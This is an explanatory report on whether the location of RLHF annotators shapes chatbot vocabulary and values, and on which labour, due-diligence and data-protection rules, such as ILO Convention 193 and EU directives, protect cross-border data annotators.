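After ChatGPT became popular, scientists noticed that words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" were appearing more often in academic writing. In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that the cause might be outsourced feedback work in Africa, because "delve" is common in Nigerian business English. If so, users could infer where the workers were located from the finished model's vocabulary.

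In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts of biomedical papers and identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and whose use in the abstracts had jumped without an obvious reason. They did not find these words to be especially common in any of the national samples in the International Corpus of English, which covers many English-speaking countries. This counts against the Nigerian explanation, but not decisively, because most of the samples contain only about a million words and a rare word like "delve" might appear just a few times in each. Juzek and Ward also asked people to choose between abstracts with and without the 21 words, but the results were inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have grown suspicious of "delve".

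Juzek and Ward tried again in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). This time they had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, from before and after feedback training, continue the same scientific abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, and the earlier one 0.6 times. Llama's developers had also trained the later version to follow instructions, but Juzek and Ward considered feedback the most plausible cause of the change in vocabulary.

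To test whether people prefer such words, they created 30 pairs of abstracts. Both abstracts in a pair covered the same research at about the same length, but one had many more of the words that the later version favoured. They excluded texts containing "delve" and the other best-known AI words, which readers might have recognised, so the experiment tests preferences for this type of vocabulary and not for "delve" itself.

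Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire annotators there. About 90 percent were from Africa and the rest from South-East Asia. The researchers excluded 187 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining participants' 4,039 ratings, the text with more AI-style words was preferred 52.4 percent of the time.

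A preference this small could still matter. In the reward formula, a 52.4 percent majority gives the favoured text a reward about 0.1 higher than the other text's. With the settings OpenAI used for InstructGPT, complete optimisation would in theory multiply the odds of the favoured text by about 120.

But the preference may not be real. Each person rated up to 20 pairs, so the ratings are not independent. Juzek and Ward ran a second analysis that allows for this, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts the result, 52.4 percent, only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which chance could easily produce. The very small p-value they give for this analysis comes from comparing 52.4 percent with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50 percent. Another result fits the theory badly. The use of "nuanced" had grown more than that of any other word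 after feedback training, yet people chose the AI-style text containing it only 46.6 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to readers, as "delve" had.

Even a solid preference would not have shown that location matters, because the study had no comparison group from rich countries, and annotators there might like these words just as much. Juzek and Ward say they can't separate the effects of geography, dialect, age and the task itself. Annotators tend to be young, and most of these words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. Someone skimming an unfamiliar abstract might also take an impressive word as a sign of quality, wherever they live.

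A comparison group would have to be large. If Canadians really had no preference, researchers would need about 6,800 usable ratings from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 points. At this experiment's exclusion rate, they would have to recruit almost 700 people in each place, and more to account for repeated ratings by the same person.

### Whose values do models express?

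Surveys of models mostly suggest that annotators don't pass on the typical values of their countries. If they did, a model with many annotators in Africa and South Asia should express some of those regions' values. In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's answers to international opinion polls with those of people around the world. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

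Zhang and colleagues found a similar lean in more recent models. They gave 21 models the same everyday requests as the people in their survey, and the models' English answers were almost all secular-rational and favoured self-expression. Only 41 percent of the people surveyed had preferences within the range the models covered. In the World Values Survey, northern European countries score high on both secular-rational and self-expression values, while Nigeria and several other African countries are near the opposite corner. The 21 models date from early 2025 or before, so developers have since replaced most of them.

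How strongly this counts against models picking up their annotators' values depends on who the annotators were. Anthropic's early annotators lived in the United States, so the American lean that Durmus and colleagues found is what one would expect if the model had picked up their values. The same lean in InstructGPT would be stronger evidence against it, since nearly half of the annotators who gave a nationality were Filipino or Bangladeshi. For newer models, outsiders mostly can't check who the annotators were.

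Annotators also differ from most of their compatriots. A Filipino with a degree and fluent English who works online for an American company may have more in common with a graduate in Chicago than with a rice farmer in Luzon. In a 2023 study, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found that models trained on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. So the surveys are good evidence that models don't absorb the average values of annotators' countries, but much weaker evidence about whether models absorb the values of the particular people vendors hire.

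Lai and colleagues compared models with annotators more directly. They profiled how four small models from Meta and Alibaba differed from human raters, and checked which annotators in Mostafazadeh Davani's dataset had the most similar profiles. If a group were no closer to a model than anyone else, 25 percent of its members would be among the closest quarter of annotators. The figure was about 29 percent for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and about 22 percent for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, even though those men were the largest group in the dataset.

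The gap is modest, and it isn't a simple divide between Western countries and the rest of the world. Young women from India were slightly closer to the models than young women from North America or western Europe. The pattern also changed when Lai and colleagues built the models' profiles from Mostafazadeh Davani's own comments instead of three other datasets. In that test, young African men were a little closer than average to one Llama model and much further than average from another. Each profile had only three numbers, which may partly explain why the results for all four models were nearly identical in the other tests.

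Models also resemble one another more than people do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on more than 2,200 dilemmas, such as whether to help a friend study or get enough sleep before an exam. Ten people judged each dilemma. When the people split evenly on a dilemma, a single model asked repeatedly still gave the same advice more than 90 percent of the time on average, and ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83 percent of the time.

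If annotators' nationality had a strong effect, developers that hire in different places should produce models with noticeably different values. The similarity between models' values suggests that something the developers share matters more. That could be the text they train on or the annotators themselves, since some vendors work for several developers.

Surveys of models' values need some caution. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' answers about their own values are a poor guide to their advice. For example, many agreed that people should think before acting but then recommended impulsive choices. Answers to poll questions also depend on the wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) proposes asking each question in 30 different ways and comparing the variation this causes with the differences between models. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of the problem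 by analysing ordinary answers instead of asking models for their opinions.

### Other sources of a model's values

A language model learns a great deal about what people value before any annotator sees its answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of this carries over into reward models, which developers usually build from an existing language model. They had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. They compared two that the same developer had trained on the same preference labels. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

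The difference appeared across ten leading reward models. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The gap was about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models before any preference training. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference reappeared and was "surprisingly durable".

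Two companies could therefore buy labels from the same office in Nairobi and get reward models with different values. The study shows that a model's starting point can still affect its values after a large amount of human feedback. It doesn't explain why models lean towards Western opinion, because Google and Meta are both American and it didn't compare countries.

The values in a model's answers can also vary with the language of the request. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models that Zhang and colleagues tested still mostly gave secular, self-expressive answers, though less consistently than in English. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, an introduction to an essay about Wikipedia stressed inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but saving time and removing economic barriers in Hindi. Hindi text from the internet is a likely cause, because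 almost all preference datasets are in English. But a developer that does collect feedback in Hindi probably gets it from Indians, so some of the shift could come from those annotators.

Lai and colleagues also blame the original training text for the distance between models and young African men, because they think it contains too few African views on what counts as offensive. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on different text.

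The instructions given to annotators could produce the same lean, since a rule against assuming that users are religious would lead annotators in both Lagos and Lyon to choose secular answers. The public studies can't separate this effect from that of the training text, because companies don't publish versions of a model trained with and without a particular rule.

Users' ratings may also influence a model's values. ChatGPT sometimes shows people two answers and asks which they prefer. If OpenAI trains on these choices, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes, the countries where a chatbot is popular could affect its values as much as the countries where its developer hires annotators.

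An AI company could measure the effect of annotators' location fairly easily. It would have similarly qualified people in Nairobi and Toronto label the same set of deliberately varied answers, with the same instructions and the same pay relative to local wages. It would then train a copy of the same base model on each set of labels. It would need a third copy trained on labels from a second Toronto group, because two groups from the same city would also disagree.

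## Which rules follow the work across borders?

An annotator in Nairobi might compare chatbot answers on a platform for an American developer that sells its model in Europe. If she is a contractor, Kenyan labour law gives her little protection, and her contract may specify Delaware law. Kenya can't easily fix this alone, because the platform can stop accepting Kenyan workers and continue elsewhere. Rules that apply across borders might help. Governments could agree on common minimum standards, the countries where the developer is based or sells its model could hold it responsible for its suppliers' conduct, or the annotator could be given rights that she can enforce against a foreign company herself.

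### A treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the ILO, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the first treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Delegates vote individually, and each country sends two for its government, one for employers and one for workers. According to OnLabor, only the United States and New Zealand governments voted against the treaty. Human Rights Watch lists the UK, Argentina and Bangladesh among the abstentions.

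The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), known as Convention 193, covers paid work that a platform organises or facilitates, online or in person, whether the worker is an employee or a contractor. Human Rights Watch gives data labelling and content moderation as examples of the online work covered. The convention therefore covers the annotator in Nairobi, but it may not cover Sama's staff, because it defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making systems, and outsourcing companies rely mostly on human managers.

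If Kenya ratified the treaty, it would have to make the platform tell the annotator, before she started, how software would monitor and evaluate her work. The platform would have to pay her in full and on time. She could ask for a written explanation if an automated decision seriously harmed her access to work, and for a review if software withheld her money or closed her account. She could also see, correct and delete her personal data.

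Some of these rights are weaker than they sound. The right to have non-payment reviewed covers only an "amount due", so a platform that pays only for accepted tasks, as Toloka does, could argue that it owed nothing for a rejected one. If the client's own staff rejected the task by hand, there would be no automated decision to review. The treaty guarantees the minimum wage to employees, but governments need only consider extending it to contractors. That guarantee refers to each country's own minimum, so it would not change the wage gap between Nairobi and California.

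Workers may also stop a task that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, thinks this should protect people who see harmful content online (De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*). But someone who develops trauma over months of labelling might struggle to show that the danger was imminent on any particular day.

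Under Article 19, the law of the country where the work is done shall "preferably" govern a cross-border worker's terms, unless national law or an international agreement provides otherwise, "taking into account the contractual arrangements". A platform could cite that last phrase to defend a Delaware clause. De Stefano argues that it could not, because another article guarantees workers easy access to remedies, and a distant court is useless for a small claim. His reading is reasonable, but he advised the workers' side during the negotiations. The employers' and workers' spokespeople also agreed on this article in private, so judges will have little record of what they meant.

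The American developer has almost no duties under the treaty, because governments must divide responsibility between platforms and any intermediaries, and the developer, as the client, is normally neither. Health and safety is a partial exception, where governments must also specify the responsibilities of "other relevant actors".

Convention 193 comes into force twelve months after two countries have ratified it. None appears to have done so by early December 2026, so it can't bind anyone before December 2027. Unions in Mauritius met the labour minister in September to press for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. Countries have 12 to 18 months to put the treaty before their parliament or another competent authority. Dragstra (2026), in *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*, describes this as the time they have to decide, but there is no deadline for ratifying.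 MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, lawyers at a firm that represents employers, expect dozens of countries to ratify but not the United States (*ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*).

American refusal matters less to the annotator than whether Kenya ratifies the treaty, because each country applies it to platforms operating and people working in its own territory. But if Kenya ratified and Uganda did not, the platform could recruit in Kampala instead. The treaty will set a common minimum standard only if the countries that compete for this work adopt it.

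### Making the developer answer for its suppliers

Due diligence laws require a company to look for abuses in its supply chain and act on what it finds. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) could apply to an American developer because of its European sales. GIZ's table of supply chain laws describes the version the EU adopted in 2024. The EU has since cut the directive back through an amending directive, which took effect on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. The Belgian law firm Eubelius compares the old and new thresholds, and the German government's website CSR in Deutschland lists other cuts.

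| | 2024 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion turnover |
| Other companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| EU-wide right to damages | Yes | No |
| Ceiling on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
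| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta each sell far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU, so the directive will cover them. A newer developer could fall below the threshold even if millions of Europeans used its chatbot.

The CSDDD's annex mentions an adequate living income for self-employed workers as well as a living wage for employees, so GIZ's criticism that supply chain laws ignore the self-employed is not quite true of it. The annotator's low pay could therefore count as a harm that the developer must address. She could complain to the company or to a European regulator, but without the EU-wide right to damages, any compensation would depend on national law. Losing that right may matter less to her than the table suggests, because even the 2024 version excluded harm that a supplier had caused on its own, and the developer would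 probably blame the platform.

National laws vary in whom they reach.

| Law | Does it cover the American developer? | What could the annotator get? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's supply chain law | Only with at least 1,000 employees in Germany | A complaints procedure |
| France's vigilance law | Not directly, because it applies to very large French companies | Damages, if a covered company's failure harmed her |
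| Norway's Transparency Act | Yes, if it is large enough and liable for tax in Norway | Answers to her questions within three weeks |
| Britain's Modern Slavery Act | Yes, if it does business there and has a turnover of at least £36 million | A yearly public statement |

The laws that apply most easily to a developer also require the least of it. For example, a company covered by the reporting rule in the UK Modern Slavery Act can comply by publishing a statement that it has taken no steps against slavery in its supply chain.

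Germany's law applies mainly to a company's direct suppliers, and to indirect suppliers only once the company has evidence of a violation. It fits a German carmaker that buys labelled street scenes from a platform better than it fits the American developer. Even if the developer had 1,000 employees in Germany, labelling that its Californian head office bought might not be part of the German subsidiary's supply chain.

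The German government is also losing interest in the law. In July 2026 the governing parties agreed to limit it to a few large companies, about 150 according to van Rinsum (2026) in *Reformpaket der Koalition*. The law still applied in August, but ZDFheute's *Reiche bremst Lieferkettengesetz aus* reported that the authorities hardly checked compliance. Another ZDFheute report, *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, accuses the economics ministry of systematically weakening the regulator's checks. Fines of up to €8 million, or 2 percent of turnover for the largest companies, are little threat when compliance is hardly checked.

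GIZ adds that these laws assume a workplace an auditor can visit. The annotator works at home, and the best evidence of her working conditions is the platform's records of task times, pay and rejected work. None of the laws requires the developer to publish those records.

### A European law for work done in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives platform workers much stronger rights than Convention 193 does. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to close an account. Workers hired through an intermediary must have the same protection as those the platform hires directly.

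The directive doesn't protect the annotator in Nairobi, because it covers only work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based. If she moved to Lisbon and kept the same account with an American platform, the directive would apply to her. It doesn't cover the people Toloka pays in Kenya, even though Toloka's registered office is in the Netherlands. A platform therefore can't avoid the directive by moving its headquarters, but it can by recruiting outside the EU. The directive may widen the cost gap between annotators in Vilnius and Nairobi.

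EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*), namely Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Germany had not even published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Delay costs a large country fairly little; they note that the EU's top court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late with a directive on whistle-blowers.

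The delay lets researchers test for arbitrage. The legal cost of using contractors has gone up in four countries but not yet in most of their neighbours, and wages have not suddenly changed. If platforms now offer less work in Estonia than in Latvia, where wages are similar, the law would be a likely reason. English-language or coding tasks would test this better than tasks in Estonian, which few people outside Estonia could do. Platforms must also declare work to the authorities of the country where people do it (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Those declarations could give officials some of the figures that outside researchers lack.

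### Asking a company for your own data

Privacy law lets workers investigate an employer without waiting for an inspector. In a subject access request, a person asks a company for the data it holds about them, and the company must normally supply it. The Swiss non-profit PersonalData.IO and the African Content Moderators Union used such requests in their joint project, Data4Mods. GIZ reports that the project sought workers' data from Sama, TELUS International and Teleperformance, including records of productivity, accuracy and screen time.

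Such records can make a claim for unpaid wages much stronger, for example if a contract provides for eight hours' pay and the company's own software recorded nine hours of activity. Under the GDPR, people can also ask who has received their data, which may reveal a client whose name the vendor kept from them. But access to data doesn't itself entitle anyone to more pay, and someone still has to interpret the files and bring the claim. GIZ points out that few organisations do this work and those that do have little money.

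Whether the GDPR applies depends on where the company has offices as well as where the worker is. It covers data that a company handles in connection with the activities of an EU office, even if the person lives in Kenya, so the annotator could probably use it against Toloka. If the platform were American and had no European office, the GDPR would not apply to her records, because its rules for companies outside the EU protect only people who are in the EU. The developer's European customers would not change this, since their GDPR rights cover only their own data.

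Laws in Kenya and the Philippines, as well as the GDPR, give legal force to access requests. GIZ is wrong to claim that only the GDPR does, and its own reference list includes a policy brief on using access rights in Kenya and Nigeria. Section 26 of Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act gives people a right to access their personal data, and the Act also covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya. Regulations under the Act require an answer within seven days, compared with a month under the GDPR. The Philippines has had a right of access since 2012.

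The annotator can therefore make a request to an American platform under Kenyan law, but enforcing it is harder. Kenya's regulator can fine a company at most 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1 percent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower, while the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. A platform with no office in Kenya might ignore the regulator.

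She would have a similar problem if she sued the developer itself. The rulings against Meta suggest that a Kenyan court might hear her case, but if the developer had no assets in Kenya and refused to pay, she would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

### Certificates and published figures

A developer can also promise more than the law requires by joining a voluntary scheme. Fairwork offers a certificate to companies that meet its standards on pay and conditions in their AI supply chains. The Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group, has a code of conduct that extends to subcontractors and suppliers of contract labour, but it relies partly on companies auditing themselves.

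Buyers can also learn very little from a certificate about how a company treats its workers. GIZ explains that a business could become a B Corp, a well-known label for social and environmental performance, by scoring a total of 80 points out of 200. A good score on the environment could therefore make up for a poor one on workers. Sama has held this certificate. B Lab, the organisation behind the label, announced minimum standards for each area and outside verification from 2026.

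GIZ is also sceptical of "impact sourcing", the practice of deliberately giving outsourced work to disadvantaged people. It warns that people with few other options will accept poor conditions, and that companies can present ordinary cost-cutting as charity. Both risks are real, but the randomised trial in Nairobi found that referrals to Sama raised young people's earnings considerably, so these jobs can help people and still need better regulation.

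Publishing annotators' countries would be a smaller step than certification. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, but not to say where their annotators lived. NVIDIA published the countries for its preference dataset without giving away much about its products. Reporting hours worked in each country would be more informative than reporting the number of annotators, because a few annotators often produce most of the labels. Yearly figures by country and type of task would let outsiders see whether work moved after a court ruling, and whether the worst tasks went to the poorest countries.

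GIZ wants governments to require developers to disclose their vendors, what workers earn and how much disturbing material workers see. Developers would be least likely to disclose pay voluntarily, since those that pay badly have a strong reason to hide it. Annotators would gain nothing immediately from the pay figures, but they and their unions could use them to find out what the same client paid elsewhere.

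### Would stricter rules cost poor countries jobs?

Opponents argue that stricter rules raise the price of labour, so clients will buy less of it. This argument is most convincing when one country acts alone, as in the invented example, where an extra $0.90 an hour moved the work from C to B.

A duty on the client avoids part of this problem because it applies wherever the client buys. A developer that must check conditions in Nairobi must also check them in Kampala, so it gains little by moving work from one to the other. But it might leave both, because looking for abuses among thousands of home workers in Kenya is more trouble than hiring people in Canada. The easiest way to deal with a risky supplier is to drop it, as Meta dropped Sama. The German and EU laws try to limit this by encouraging companies to fix problems before they leave.

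There is little direct evidence on data work. GIZ leaves the effect of Europe's supply chain laws on workers in poorer countries to future research. The nearest evidence comes from clothing and shoe factories. Campaigns against sweatshops in Indonesia brought large pay rises but made smaller plants more likely to close. In Bangladesh, the economist Laura Boudreau ran a randomised trial in which foreign clothing brands made some of their suppliers obey a local law on safety committees. Compliance improved, with no measurable loss of jobs or wages. The two results are compatible because committees cost much less than large pay rises.

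Most of the duties in Convention 193 are closer in cost to the safety committees than to the pay rises. Explaining a deduction or having a person review a closed account takes some staff time. In the invented example, country B's compliance costs were $0.30 per usable hour of work, and doubling them would raise the total price by about 5 percent. Reclassifying contractors as employees could cost much more, which may explain why the treaty leaves so much of that question to national law.

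The other part of the objection is that developers can switch to AI feedback if human labels become more expensive. If a vendor charges $12.50 an hour, as Sama charged OpenAI, and an annotator compares 20 pairs of answers an hour, each comparison costs about $0.63. Another $0.90 an hour would raise that to $0.67. A model might do the same comparison for about a cent. Developers therefore already have an overwhelming reason to use a model wherever its judgement is good enough, with or without new labour law, and an extra four or five cents is unlikely to change their decision where it isn't.

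The extra cost could matter for tasks between these extremes, such as those where a person only checks a model's suggestions and the developer can choose how many to check. Simple labelling jobs are probably the most exposed, and many are in poorer countries. But these jobs are insecure even without stricter rules. Remotasks, for example, dropped workers in 2024.
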